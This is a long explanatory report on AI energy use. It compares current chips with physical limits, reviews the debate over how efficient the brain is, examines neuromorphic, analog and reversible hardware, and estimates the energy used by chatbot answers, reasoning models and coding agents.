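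Chips have moved only a little closer to the limit since the H100. Rubin's 16-bit peak of 2.2 × 10^12 FLOP per joule is 1.6 times the H100's, but still a factor of about 130 below the limit. Its 4-bit peak is higher, at 1.9 × 10^13 FLOP per joule, but the limit for 4-bit numbers is higher too, and the peak is a factor of about 250 below it.

If 16-bit efficiency grew by 40% a year from Rubin's level, it would reach the central estimate in 14 or 15 years. At the rate of improvement from the H100 to Rubin, it would take about 40 years.

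The estimated 4-bit limit is about 90 times Carlsmith's best guess for the brain's efficiency, 5 × 10^13 FLOP per joule. If that guess is right, conventional chips could become far more efficient than the brain. But the limit is slightly below the top of his range, 5 × 10^15 FLOP per joule. If the brain is that efficient, conventional chips may never match it.

Data centres would fall short of the limit even if chips reached it, because Ho and colleagues modelled only the short wires inside an arithmetic unit and left out cooling and the longer wires that bring data from memory. However, their estimate doesn't apply to designs that depart from ordinary CMOS, such as analog circuits, optical connections and chips that calculate inside their memory.

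### Cannell's case that the brain is near a practical limit

Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and computer hardware, has argued that the brain is within about a factor of ten of the best that any irreversible computer of its size could do, a category that includes the brain and all ordinary chips. He was disputing AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's claim that the brain is about a million times less efficient than thermodynamics allows. Both men cared about the answer because it affects how far and how fast AI hardware might surpass the brain.

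Cannell's argument rests mainly on wiring. He says a reliable bit takes about 1 electronvolt, or 1.6 × 10^-19 joules, which is some 50 times the Landauer bound. He models a wire as a row of tiles, each about a nanometre long, roughly the size of an electron's quantum wave. Moving a bit from one tile to the next takes about that much energy again, so the wire uses about 10^-19 joules per bit per nanometre, or 100 femtojoules per bit per millimetre. A lower voltage and error correction might reduce this to 10 femtojoules per bit per millimetre.

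He estimates that the brain has 10^18 nanometres of wiring that carries an average of 10 bits a second:

10^18 nm × 10 bits per second × 10^-19 J per bit per nm = 1 W

The synapses need a similar amount. Cannell treats each arriving impulse as an analog multiplication, in which the size of a current represents a number. For the multiplication to be as precise as 8-bit arithmetic, the current must consist of about 100,000 charged particles, which takes about 10^-15 joules. At 10^14 to 10^15 multiplications a second, this adds 0.1 to 1 watt. A brain that runs on 10 to 20 watts would then have little to gain from a better design.

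*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (DaemonicSigil, 2023) disputes each step of Cannell's argument. A reliable bit does need a high energy barrier, but the machine can recover all of that energy except kT ln 2. Multiplication can be digital, and the Landauer bound for a digital 8-bit multiplication is at most 0.32 electronvolts, compared with about 6,000 in Cannell's estimate. Moving a bit requires no minimum energy, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using any.

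Cannell replied that these savings apply to reversible computers, which he had already excluded. Ordinary circuits and neurons both dissipate the whole energy of a bit. Light can carry signals with little loss, but its wavelength is about a thousand times too large for the dense wiring inside a chip. He accepted that he should say "limits for conventional computation" rather than "thermodynamic limits". Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who offered a prize for the best criticism of Cannell's argument, agreed with him on this point in *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell’s Brain Efficiency* (2023).

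A more damaging objection concerns ordinary wires. In *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses* (2023), the physicist Steven Byrnes rejected the idea that a wire is a row of separate bits. Suppose the voltage at one end of a wire a tenth of a millimetre long rises over a tenth of a nanosecond. The signal crosses the wire so much faster than this that the voltage rises almost simultaneously along its whole length. Neighbouring parts never hold different values, so none has to erase an old bit to copy a new one, and Landauer's principle sets no minimum energy loss per nanometre.

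Another critic tested the model on a real product, a thick coaxial cable. *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* (2023), Oldenziel's account of the contest, reproduces the calculation. A 100-metre length of the cable loses about 0.9 watts as heat when 1 watt is sent into it, and can carry about 160 billion bits a second. That is roughly 0.06 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, far below Cannell's minimum of 10. Cannell answered that in a thick wire the tile should be as long as the distance an electron travels between collisions, and that the model then gives the right value. But if tile length depends on the type of wire, it's hard to see the model as a fundamental limit.

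Cannell also pointed out that his figure of 100 femtojoules matches the measured energy use of wires on chips. But the wires' capacitance explains the match just as well. A typical wire has a capacitance of 1 to 2 × 10^-10 farads per metre, so charging it to 1 volt and draining it uses 100 to 200 femtojoules per millimetre. At the 0.1 volts that Ho and colleagues consider possible, the same wire would use only 1 to 2 femtojoules per millimetre, several times less than Cannell's low figure.

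Oldenziel had given a talk supporting Cannell's view before the contest. By the end he was much more sceptical and thought the tile model "likely invalid", though he described himself as a layman. Ege Erdil, who co-wrote the CMOS estimate, was one of the four winners.

The critics seem to be right that Cannell hasn't found a law of physics. His broader point, that a brain-like machine with billions of metres of slow, irreversible wiring would be hard to run on much less than a watt, may still be roughly true as a claim about engineering. Levy and Calvert's estimate of 3.5 watts for communication in the cortex is at least compatible with it. But whether it holds depends on what voltages and materials future engineers can use, which the Landauer bound doesn't determine.

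### The claim that the brain is 79% efficient

Ma and Guo go much further than Cannell and put the brain at 79% of the Landauer bound itself, but they assume it performs six exaflops on only 3 watts.

The result depends heavily on these assumptions. If the brain performs 10^15 FLOP/s, as in Carlsmith's best guess, the efficiency drops to about 0.013%, even with the 128 erased bits per FLOP that Ma and Guo assume. If they had kept their FLOP/s estimate but divided by the brain's full 20 watts, they would have got 12%. They reach 3 watts partly by subtracting about 9 watts for keeping the body warm, which is odd because nearly all the energy the brain uses, including for computation, ends up as heat.

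The 79% also measures a different quantity from Cannell's. He argued that the brain is close to the best efficiency an irreversible machine with long wires and noisy parts can achieve, and such a machine would still use far more energy than kT ln 2 per bit.

### Computing without erasing

The Landauer bound applies only to erasure, so a computer that never erased anything could in principle go below it. Reversible computing aims to do this by combining operations that lose no information with hardware that loses almost no energy in carrying them out, according to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Michael Frank* (2020).

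The first part is straightforward in theory. An adder that keeps one of its inputs is reversible, since anyone who has the sum, 81, and one input, 58, can recover the other input, 23. But a long calculation accumulates intermediate results, and erasing them would use up the energy the machine had saved. Charles Bennett, a physicist at IBM, found a way to avoid this. The computer works out the answer, copies it to blank memory, then runs the calculation backwards, which returns the memory holding the intermediate results to its starting state without erasing anything. Running backwards takes extra time and memory, but Carlsmith's understanding is that the overhead is manageable.

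The hardware is harder. When an ordinary circuit charges a wire abruptly, it loses half of CV² as heat, where C is the wire's capacitance and V is the voltage. If the voltage instead rises gradually over a time t, the loss is about

(RC/t) × CV²

where R is the resistance and t is much longer than RC. The circuit can then draw the charge back out just as gradually and use it again. Taking twice as long halves the loss per operation, but the machine also does half as much work per second, so its owner has to buy twice as many chips to keep up. Slowing down also stops paying at some point, because the transistors leak for longer during each operation. And the power supply has to take back and store the returned energy with very little loss of its own.

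Designers would also have to rework their circuits so that signals arrive in sync. Ho and colleagues left reversible chips out of their estimate for this reason.

In 2023 Cannell described reversible computing as more or less one researcher, Frank, and some graduate students. It has since drawn some commercial interest. Vaire Computing, a start-up that Frank joined, planned a test chip for 2025 that would recover part of the energy used in arithmetic. Beating the Landauer bound would require recovering far more. A chip that used as much energy per operation as the H100 but recovered 99% of it would still use more than two million times kT ln 2 for each FLOP. The accelerators that Nvidia, Google, Amazon and Microsoft sell or run in 2026 are still irreversible.

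## Why is the brain so economical, and can hardware copy it?

Neuroscientists and engineers attribute the brain's efficiency to the way it is organised. Its parts don't work near a physical limit, since each impulse at a synapse uses millions of times more energy than the Landauer bound. Some of these researchers build "neuromorphic" hardware that copies parts of the brain's organisation.

### How the brain saves energy

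The brain stores information where it uses it. A synapse both stores the strength of a connection and applies it to incoming signals, so, as Riaz explains, the brain never has to pause to find information. IBM's NorthPole chip copies this with ordinary digital parts. Each of its 256 cores has memory beside its arithmetic units, and the chips hold the whole model while they run it. But on-chip memory takes up a lot of space. In *A Scalable NorthPole System with End-to-End Vertical Integration*, DeBole, Appuswamy and colleagues (2025) spread a model with 8 billion parameters over 84 NorthPole cards and calculate that one with 120 billion would need 440.

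In August 2026 Nvidia announced full production of Groq 3 LPX, an accelerator that also relies on on-chip memory. Nvidia lists 500 megabytes per chip, readable at 150 terabytes a second, several times Rubin's rate. But a rack of 256 chips holds only 128 gigabytes, less than half as much as a single Rubin, so Nvidia pairs the racks with Rubin systems. It projects that the combination will deliver up to 35 times the throughput per megawatt on trillion-parameter models.

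Few neurons are active at once. By Olin-Ammentorp's figures, a typical neuron receives about 4,200 impulses a second through 6,000 synapses but fires only once every 1.4 seconds, because excitatory and inhibitory inputs nearly cancel out. This saves energy because every impulse a neuron sends sets off activity at thousands of synapses. AI developers can do something similar on existing hardware with "mixture of experts" models, in which a small network sends each token to a few subnetworks, called experts, and leaves the rest idle. This reduces the arithmetic for each token, but memory still has to hold every expert. Tokens in a large batch also go to different experts, so the chip may still have to read most of the model.

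Another saving comes from sending signals only when something changes. In an event camera, which imitates the retina, each pixel reports only changes in the light it receives, so a still scene produces almost no data. Spiking chips apply the same principle to computing, with each artificial neuron doing most of its computation when a spike arrives. Intel's Hala Point system combines Loihi 2 spiking chips into a network of more than a billion neurons. SpiNNaker2, which grew out of a project to simulate brains, uses many small processors that exchange spikes. These chips suit cameras and microphones, whose input often stays the same. Text probably offers fewer chances to skip work, since every token is new.

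Neurons are also slow and run at low voltage. A resting neuron holds about 0.065 volts across its membrane and can fire at most about a thousand times a second, while a chip runs at around 0.65 volts and billions of cycles a second. The energy needed to charge a wire rises with the square of the voltage, so a tenth of the voltage means a hundredth of the energy. Chip designers can't simply copy the brain's low voltage, because transistors switch slowly at low voltage. Olin-Ammentorp observes that a neuron only has to be fast enough for the body to react in time, but a processor is expensive and has to do enough work to pay for itself.

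The engineer Carver Mead coined the word "neuromorphic" in the late 1980s for circuits that run this slowly. He ran transistors below the voltage at which they fully switch on, where current depends on voltage much as it does in a neuron's ion channels. In 1990 he argued that biology computes with 10,000 to a billion times less energy than digital logic because it exploits the physics of its parts. Few later chips used his approach. *What is neuromorphic about neuromorphic computing?* (Chakrabartty, Thakur and Andreou, 2026) reports that most current platforms, including the largest spiking systems, are digital circuits that emulate neurons, which adds an overhead to every spike that the paper calls a "digital tax".

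The brain tolerates noise, which lets it use weaker signals and less reliable parts. Synapses release their transmitter unpredictably, and their strengths are only about as precise as the 4-bit numbers that AI chips already use. Chakrabartty and colleagues want engineers to go further and use noise. A computer searching for the best solution to a problem can get stuck on a mediocre one, and random disturbances help it escape. Digital machines have to calculate these disturbances, whereas an analog circuit gets them from the random motion of its electrons. But Chakrabartty and colleagues say an analog system of a few hundred units is still a "laboratory curiosity", and making one much larger is an unsolved research problem.

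Three-dimensional wiring saves the brain energy too, because it keeps connections short. A million units laid out flat form a square 1,000 units across, but stacked in a cube they are only 100 across. Levy and Calvert estimate that even with short wires, the cortex uses far more energy on communication than on computation. Chipmakers can print advanced circuits in little more than one layer, so they get a third dimension mainly by stacking and bonding finished chips. The brain also has far fewer connections than it could have. In a dense artificial network, every unit in one layer connects to every unit in the next, so doubling the units in each layer quadruples the connections. A neuron connects to a few thousand others however large the brain is. In *Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence*, Chiel, Coggan and colleagues (2026) therefore say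 the brain's energy use grows in proportion to its number of neurons, while that of GPUs grows with the square. This overstates the difference for a mixture of experts, which isn't fully connected.

### Tests against GPUs

The best-known result comes from Appuswamy, Debole and colleagues (2024), in *Breakthrough low-latency, high-energy-efficiency LLM inference performance using NorthPole*, who ran a language model with 3 billion parameters and reported 72.7 times as many tokens per joule as an H100. A more recent test, by Abreu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2*, found about half the energy per token of a small GPU. Both ratios depend heavily on the baseline, as the table shows in millijoules (thousandths of a joule, mJ) per token:

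| Task | Brain-inspired chip | GPU | Lower energy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Writing, 3 billion parameters | NorthPole, 28 requests: 24 mJ | H100, 1 request: 1,720 mJ | NorthPole, 73× |
| Writing, 3 billion parameters | NorthPole, 28 requests: 24 mJ | H100, 16 requests: 209 mJ | NorthPole, 9× |
| Writing, 3 billion parameters | NorthPole, 28 requests: 24 mJ | L4, 64 requests: 52 mJ | NorthPole, 2.2× |
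| Writing, small models | Loihi 2, 370 million parameters: 405 mJ | Jetson, 500 million parameters: 785 mJ | Loihi 2, 1.9× |
| Reading a 16,000-token prompt | Loihi 2, 370 million parameters: 3.7 mJ | H100, same model: 0.9 mJ | H100, 4× |

The 73-fold result compares NorthPole serving 28 requests with an H100 serving one. Appuswamy and colleagues chose that baseline because it was the fastest GPU result, at 2.5 milliseconds per token. NorthPole took about 1 millisecond. The comparison is fair for someone who needs the quickest possible reply. For a busy chatbot, the L4, a low-power Nvidia GPU, is a better baseline, although each of its users waited 46 milliseconds per token.

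Other choices also favoured NorthPole. It did its arithmetic mostly on 4-bit numbers, while the GPUs combined 4-bit parameters with 16-bit inputs. Appuswamy and colleagues also assumed that each GPU drew the same power at every batch size, which may overstate its energy use when it served one request. However, NorthPole is made with a 12-nanometre process, several generations older than the H100's, so a modern version might do better. NorthPole was almost as accurate as the original 16-bit model, scoring 0.292 against 0.300 on a test of Python programming.

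These figures are for the cards alone. When DeBole and colleagues ran their 8-billion-parameter model, the 84 cards and their servers drew 10.0 kilowatts, and the cards must have drawn less than half of that. The system produced 9,552 tokens a second, including the time spent reading prompts, or about 1.05 joules per token. The model was about as accurate as the original, averaging 56.8 on 19 benchmarks compared with the original's 56.4.

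DeBole and colleagues don't compare the system's energy use with a GPU's. As a rough estimate, if energy use rises in proportion to the number of parameters, the H100's 0.21 joules at 16 requests becomes 0.56 joules for a model with 8 billion parameters. Epoch AI's allowance for the rest of the server raises that to 0.85 joules. The H100 would then use slightly less energy than NorthPole, but each user would wait longer for the next token.

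The Loihi 2 comparison was less fair. Abreu and colleagues adapted a model whose main weights are all −1, 0 or 1 times a common factor, so additions can replace most multiplications. They compared it with two conventional models on the Jetson Orin Nano, a 15-watt board for robots and other small devices. The Jetson used 16-bit numbers, although 8-bit weights like Loihi's would have halved the data it had to read. Loihi's model averaged 39.6 on six language tests, while Qwen2, the 500-million-parameter model on the Jetson, averaged 51.1. Most of that gap seems to come from training, because a conventional model trained like Loihi's scored only 41.1. The Loihi figures are also estimates from an unfinished implementation.

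Abreu and colleagues also ran the Loihi model on an H100, which used about 10 joules per token when generating text for one user, 24 times as much as Loihi. But the H100 produced only 13 tokens a second. Its memory is fast enough to read a model of that size more than 4,000 times a second, so the chip must have spent nearly all its time waiting for something else, probably the software. Reading a long prompt is a better test of the hardware because the chip can process many tokens together. On that task, the H100 used a quarter of Loihi's energy.

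Spikes save energy only on hardware that can exploit them. *SymbolicLight V1* (2026) describes a language model that passes spikes through part of its network. On an ordinary GPU, the model used about 2.8 joules per token, compared with 0.9 for a GPT-2 model of similar size. Both figures are rough estimates from single power readings, but the spiking model was also four times slower. GPUs are fast at multiplying large blocks of numbers, and they gain little from zeros scattered through a block.

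Spiking hardware can lose its energy advantage when data moves on and off the chip. In *A Spiking Sequence Generator for Polar Trajectories on Neuromorphic Hardware* (2026), a SpiNNaker2 chip simulated a spiking network with less energy than a consumer CPU or GPU, but moving data to and from the chip took 10 to 100 times as much energy as it did for the CPU or GPU. A robot with spiking sensors might avoid much of this energy use, but a chip attached to an ordinary computer can't.

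### Analog computing inside memory

Analog in-memory chips copy the brain more closely, because the memory cells themselves do the multiplying. Each cell stores a weight as its conductance, which is how easily it lets current through. The chip applies a voltage that represents the input, and the current through the cell is the voltage times the conductance. Currents from many cells then flow into one wire, where they add up. The chip therefore does a whole column of multiplications and additions at once, without moving any weights.

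The chip then has to turn the total current back into a digital number. Olin-Ammentorp argues that these conversions, together with more efficient digital arithmetic, have reduced the energy savings. Cells also vary, drift and wear out. *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* (2025), a survey, describes such chips as well suited to inference, where the weights stay fixed and engineers can calibrate once. Training is harder because it makes many small changes to the weights, and errors in the cells can be larger than those changes.

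Until recently these chips were also far too small for language models. In *3D-NAND-CIM*, Narayanan, Vasilopoulos and colleagues (2026) tackled this by bonding a logic chip to three-dimensional flash memory, the kind used in storage drives. Their prototype, from IBM and the memory maker Micron, holds about 25 million weights and packs them 12 times as densely as the best earlier analog chip in their comparison. At that density, 8 billion weights would take up about 1,600 square millimetres, the area of two NorthPole chips.

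The prototype ran an image-recognition network at close to its normal accuracy, with software handling the steps other than matrix multiplication. On pictures in ten categories, it got 95.96% right, compared with 96.39% for software alone. The gap was wider with a hundred categories, where it got 76.57% right, compared with 79.8%. Nobody has yet shown how much accuracy a large language model would lose on such hardware.

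The flash chip performed 4.2 trillion operations per joule. Earlier analog chips in the same comparison reached 5 to 21 trillion, and Rubin's 8-bit peak is between 7.6 and 9.7 trillion, so the flash chip is less efficient than a fully busy GPU. But it doesn't need many users to be efficient. An H100 serving one person performs only about 9 billion operations per joule, more than 400 times fewer than the flash chip. A complete system built on flash would have a smaller advantage, because the 4.2 trillion covers only the part that does the multiplication.

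### Hinton's mortal computers

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, thinks analog hardware could save much more energy, but with a drawback. In a Cambridge lecture, *Two Paths to Intelligence* (2023), he argued that digital computers need a lot of energy and precise manufacturing so that every machine can run exactly the same computation. A machine that learns doesn't need to match others exactly, so it could use very low-power analog circuits and learn to exploit the quirks of its own parts.

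Its parameters would then be useless on any other machine. Hinton calls such a computation mortal because "it dies with the hardware" (2022 paper, quoted in *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation*, 2024). A new machine could learn from an old one by imitating its outputs, but the lecture abstract in *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture* (Centre for the Study of Existential Risk) calls this "a slow and painful process".

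A digital model lasts as long as somebody keeps a copy of its parameters. Many copies can also train on different data and pool what they learn by averaging their parameters. Hinton says in a later abstract, for the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture*, that this makes digital models millions of times more efficient than people at sharing information. A 10-gigabyte model has 8 × 10^10 bits of parameters. Olin-Ammentorp puts human speech at around 10 bits a second, so dictating them would take about 250 years. Not every bit of a parameter is useful knowledge, but the gap is so large that Hinton's point would hold even after a big correction.

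Digital machines can share one training run, but a thousand mortal machines would each have to learn separately, so they would save energy overall only if learning also took much less energy. Samuel Dillavou and his colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania are working on this by building networks of resistors that learn. Dillavou told Communications of the ACM that such a network's energy use depends only on how long it is switched on, so one that runs three times as fast is three times as efficient.

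Analog hardware doesn't have to be mortal, however. Narayanan and colleagues programmed each flash cell to one of 16 target levels, and an engineer could write the same levels into another chip, with slightly different errors. Making such copies gives up part of what Hinton hopes to gain, because the cells have to be accurate enough to match their targets closely. NorthPole, Loihi 2 and SpiNNaker2 are digital, so their models can be copied exactly.

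### Will brain-like hardware close the gap?

Chiel and colleagues argue that today's AI is based on a 1950s picture of the brain and leaves out much that neuroscientists have learned since. Real neurons differ from one another, process signals in their branches, and adjust their synapses over tens of milliseconds as well as over days. People and animals can also learn from a single example. Chiel and colleagues suspect that copying more of these features would save a lot of energy, but they don't estimate how much any one would contribute. Their largest figure, a million-fold gap between the brain and the largest supercomputer, is a difference in total power, not energy per task.

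The neuromorphic engineer Gert Cauwenberghs shares their hope. In an announcement from the University of Texas at San Antonio, he describes a path towards both the scale and the "extreme efficiency" of the mammalian brain. Sparsity is central to it, and the developing brain becomes sparse by growing many connections and then pruning most of them.

Chakrabartty and colleagues believe in the goal of brain-like efficiency but doubt that digital chips imitating neurons are the way to reach it. GPUs are already excellent digital simulators, so they find it "far from clear" that such chips can ever decisively outperform them. They think the large energy savings will come from machines that use their own physics to compute. They also want the field to prove an advantage over GPUs on specific problems, just as quantum computing researchers have to prove one over ordinary computers.

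Olin-Ammentorp would look to biology for help with dense, cheap memory and with learning, more than with arithmetic, which he says chip companies are already improving as fast as they can. The brain changes mainly the regions involved in an experience, and during sleep it replays new memories in a way that protects old ones. Standard AI training adjusts every parameter, and a model trained only on new data can lose skills it had before. He suggests storing a model's long-term knowledge in flash, which wears out if rewritten too often, and its recent experience in memory that tolerates constant rewriting. His proposal is meant more for robots and automated laboratories than for data centres, which can already share the cost of memory among many users.

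The tests so far fit his view better than the optimists'. NorthPole has the strongest results on language models, and it got them by moving memory next to ordinary multiplication circuits, without using spikes. Dharmendra Modha, who led its development, told *PNAS* that his team is "driven not so much by neuroscience" as by the mathematics of the design (Modha, 2025). But nobody has built a useful-sized version of the kind of machine Chakrabartty and colleagues want, so we can infer little from these tests about what such a machine could do.

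The first customers for spiking chips have been outside the data centre. The Australian company BrainChip sells one for cameras and sensors that must run on very little power. Riaz expects neuromorphic chips to work alongside GPUs in jobs like these instead of replacing them.

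## How much energy does one AI answer or task use?

A short text answer from a chatbot takes about 0.3 watt-hours, or roughly 1,000 joules, according to most estimates since 2025. A reasoning model, which writes out long working before it answers, uses ten times as much or more. A programming job given to an AI agent may use several hundred times as much, though there is much less evidence for that figure.

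### Reading the prompt, then writing the answer

A language model handles a request in two phases. During prefill, it processes all the prompt's tokens together, so the chip reads the model's parameters from memory once for the whole prompt. During decoding, it generates the answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it, and the chip has to read the parameters again for every new token. Decoding usually takes most of the energy, even when each read serves many users at once.

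The chip also stores intermediate results, called the KV cache, for every token. As an answer gets longer, the chip must read more of this data for each new token. Fewer conversations also fit in its memory at once, so each accounts for a larger share of the energy. Yang and Armour (2026), in *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs Across Benchmarks, Reasoning Modes*, measured this effect in four models allowed to write up to 128,000 tokens. Tokens in the last 8,000 took 2.0 to 4.9 times as much energy as those in the first 8,000. By then the chips were handling 19% to 37% as many requests at once as at the start, but they still drew 78% to 94% of their initial power.

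Epoch AI's *How much energy does ChatGPT use?*, published in 2025, estimates the energy of a typical answer from GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main chatbot model:

1. Generating a token takes about two operations for each parameter in use. With 100 billion parameters in use and an answer of 500 tokens, that is 2 × 10^11 × 500 = 10^14 FLOP.
2. An H100 could do this in 0.1 seconds at its peak speed. At 10% of its peak, a rough guess for chatbots, it needs 1 second.
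3. Each H100 accounts for up to 1,500 watts, including its share of the server and building. At 70% of that, 1 second takes 1,050 joules, or about 0.3 Wh.

OpenAI hasn't published how many parameters its model has or how busy its chips are. Epoch AI tended to assume high values and says that other assumptions could give anything from 0.1 to 4 Wh.

This calculation leaves out the prompt, which adds little when someone types a short question. A prompt of 10,000 tokens, about the length of a short research paper, raises Epoch AI's estimate to 2.5 Wh, and one of 100,000 tokens raises it to almost 40 Wh. Energy use grows faster than prompt length because the model relates each token to all the earlier ones. Processing a long uploaded document takes this energy only once, since later questions can reuse the stored results.

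### What different estimates include

Google's measurement of its Gemini assistant is the best evidence of how much energy a short answer uses, because Elsworth and colleagues metered the power supplies of machines serving real users. They also counted the smaller models that sort and route prompts. Their full figure of 0.24 Wh is 1.7 times what the active chips alone used across the same data centres. Their narrower figure of 0.10 Wh covers only the active chips in the most efficient data centres.

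The 0.24 Wh median is the average energy per prompt of one Google model. Elsworth and colleagues ranked Google's models by average energy per prompt and found the one that served the middle prompt. They don't disclose which model it was or how long its answers were. They avoided a simple average over all prompts because a few very long ones would have dominated it.

That choice suits a person who wants to know about a typical question, but multiplying the median by the number of prompts would underestimate Google's total. The size of the gap is clearer in a model by Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues (2025), in *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling*. They work at Microsoft, and they calculated

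energy per answer = PUE × server power × tokens in the answer ÷ tokens generated per second

For example, a server that draws 7,000 watts and generates 2,300 tokens a second for all its users, in a building with a PUE of 1.2, uses about 1,100 joules (0.3 Wh) for a 300-token answer. The researchers drew 10,000 random combinations of answer length, power and PUE for large open models and got a median of 0.31 Wh, with half the results between 0.16 and 0.60 Wh. They estimated that a billion answers a day would use 0.7 gigawatt-hours, or 0.7 Wh each, because long answers pull up the average, and spare machines, networking and uneven demand add another 31%.

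Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in a June 2025 blog post that the average ChatGPT query uses 0.34 Wh (quoted in Willison, 2025), but he didn't explain what that figure covers. The highest recent figure is 0.6 Wh for a 100-word message to a free chatbot, from Epoch AI's guide *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026). This includes a share of the energy used to develop the model.

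| Estimate | Wh | What it includes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini, median prompt | 0.10 | Active chips in the most efficient data centres |
| Gemini, median prompt | 0.24 | Servers, idle machines and buildings |
| GPT-4o, Epoch AI | 0.3 | Servers and buildings |
| Large open models, Oviedo and colleagues | 0.31 | Servers and buildings |
| ChatGPT, average query | 0.34 | Not stated |
| Free chatbot, Ostrovsky | 0.6 | Answering, plus a share of development |

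Ostrovsky doesn't separate the energy used for answering from the energy used for development, so it isn't clear that development accounts for the whole difference. The close agreement among the middle rows is also slightly weaker evidence than it seems. Epoch AI and Oviedo and colleagues both assumed H100s running at about 70% of their maximum power, so their estimates aren't independent. Google's measurement is a better check on both.

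### What happened to the 3 watt-hour estimate

For about two years, the usual figure for a ChatGPT query was 3 Wh, often described as ten times the energy of a Google search. The figure came from a 2023 article by Alex de Vries, who based it on an estimate of ChatGPT's computing costs by SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry.

Epoch AI mainly objects that the SemiAnalysis estimate assumed too much text. It allowed 4,000 tokens for the prompt and 2,000 (about 1,500 words) for the answer, whereas the answers in one large collection of chatbot conversations averaged fewer than 300 tokens. De Vries also based his figure on the A100, an older and less efficient chip, running at full power. Oviedo and colleagues add that the estimate didn't reflect how large companies run their models, with many requests batched together.

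The comparison with search is also out of date. Google said in 2009 that a search used 0.3 Wh, which would be about as much as a short chatbot answer uses today. A search today probably uses less, but Oviedo and colleagues know of no newer published figure.

De Vries's estimate of 3 Wh for ChatGPT may not always have been ten times too high. Elsworth and colleagues report that the energy used by the median Gemini prompt fell 33-fold in the year to May 2025, so the median prompt in May 2024 would have used about 8 Wh. The two companies' systems may have differed greatly, but 3 Wh was at least plausible for some chatbots of the time.

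### From a chat answer to an agent's task

Bahi (2026), in *TokWatt*, collected 134 published estimates from 13 sources and adjusted them to a common boundary that includes servers and buildings but not idle machines. For each task he selected the most comparable estimates and took their median:

| Task | Wh | Range | Estimates used | Sources |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short chat answer | 0.34 | 0.16–0.99 | 7 | 5 |
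| One image | 1.2 | 0.63–13 | 3 | 2 |
| Question about a long document | 2.9 | 2.5–6.0 | 3 | 2 |
| Reasoning answer | 4.7 | 1.1–34 | 10 | 2 |
| Prompt of about 100,000 tokens | 40 | none given | 1 | 1 |
| Short video clip | 124 | 4.3–944 | 3 | 2 |
| Task delegated to a coding agent | 150 | 60–290 | 1 | 1 |
| Coding-agent session | 321 | 41–1,200 | 2 | 2 |
| A developer's day with coding agents | 2,150 | 1,200–5,900 | 2 | 2 |

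Only the first row has broad support. Of the 19 task values that Bahi derived, 12 rest on a single source. Nine of the ten estimates in the reasoning row come from one study, which estimated the energy use of commercial models from their speed and assumptions about hardware. Oviedo and colleagues got a similar median, 3.9 Wh, for answers of about 5,000 tokens. They assumed that generation doesn't slow down beyond 4,000 tokens, so their figure is probably too low for the longest answers.

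The agent figures are the least certain. They come from two people who logged how many tokens their own coding agents used and multiplied the counts by an estimated energy per token. One of them, Simon Couch, estimated 1,950 Wh per million tokens written, 390 Wh per million tokens of new input, and 39 Wh per million tokens read back from the agent's stored results.

Agents use so much energy at those rates because they work in many steps, and at each step the model rereads the whole record of the task so far. If that record is 100,000 tokens long, rereading it takes 3.9 Wh, as much as writing 2,000 new tokens. Forty such steps would take 156 Wh for rereading alone. But no AI company has published how much energy it takes to read stored tokens. The other analyst, Zeke Hausfather, tried values from 1% to 25% of the energy needed to read new input, and Bahi attributes most of the width of the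 agent ranges to this unknown.

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, published lower figures for agents in 2026. Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026) reports them as about 1.1 Wh for a standard agent request and about 50 Wh for one with reasoning. The IEA counted only the energy used by the GPUs. Multiplying by Google's ratio of 1.7 to include the rest of the data centre would raise the reasoning figure to about 85 Wh, which is within Bahi's range for a delegated task.

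This agreement is only weak evidence that the estimates are right. The IEA assumed four to six calls to the model, while a coding agent may make many more. It also relied on a benchmark that runs one request at a time, which overstates the energy per token in a busy data centre. The first choice could make its estimate too low and the second too high, so the estimates may match partly by luck. No AI company has published a measurement of the energy used by agents built on its leading models, so nobody outside the companies knows the real figures.

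### Energy per correct answer

Energy per answer doesn't measure whether the answer is right, so Yang and Armour, at the University of Oxford, measured energy and accuracy together. They tested 86 open-weight models, which anyone can download, with between 0.8 and 400 billion parameters, on hardware ranging from a gaming GPU to a server with eight H100s. They kept sending as many requests as the chips could handle, and recorded GPU energy during seven tests of mathematics, science, programming and other skills.

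One of the tests was the AIME, an American mathematics contest for strong high-school students. Each model made four attempts at 60 problems from the 2025 and 2026 contests. Yang and Armour divided the total energy used, including energy used on wrong attempts, by the number of correct answers. Among the 29 setups that got at least 80% right, a correct answer took between 1.5 and 50 Wh.

The most efficient was OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on a single workstation GPU, and the least efficient was GLM-4.7, a larger model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on the eight-H100 server. Hardware therefore explains some of the 33-fold gap, but probably not most of it. When Yang and Armour ran the same models on four types of hardware, energy use varied by at most about a factor of four, and the models' ranking hardly changed.

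These figures cover only the GPUs. Including the rest of the data centre, at Google's ratio, would raise the range to about 2.6 to 86 Wh. The original figures also apply only to busy chips. In a smaller trial on the H100 server, handling one request at a time used on average 6.6 times as much energy per token.

Yang and Armour isolated the effect of reasoning by comparing 44 pairs, each consisting of one model run with reasoning on and off on the same hardware. Switching it on multiplied energy use by about 3.7 and raised the average score across the seven tests by a median of 4.5 points out of 100. The score fell in eight pairs, partly because Yang and Armour limited the length of answers. Models hit that limit in 17% of cases with reasoning on, compared with 3% with it off.

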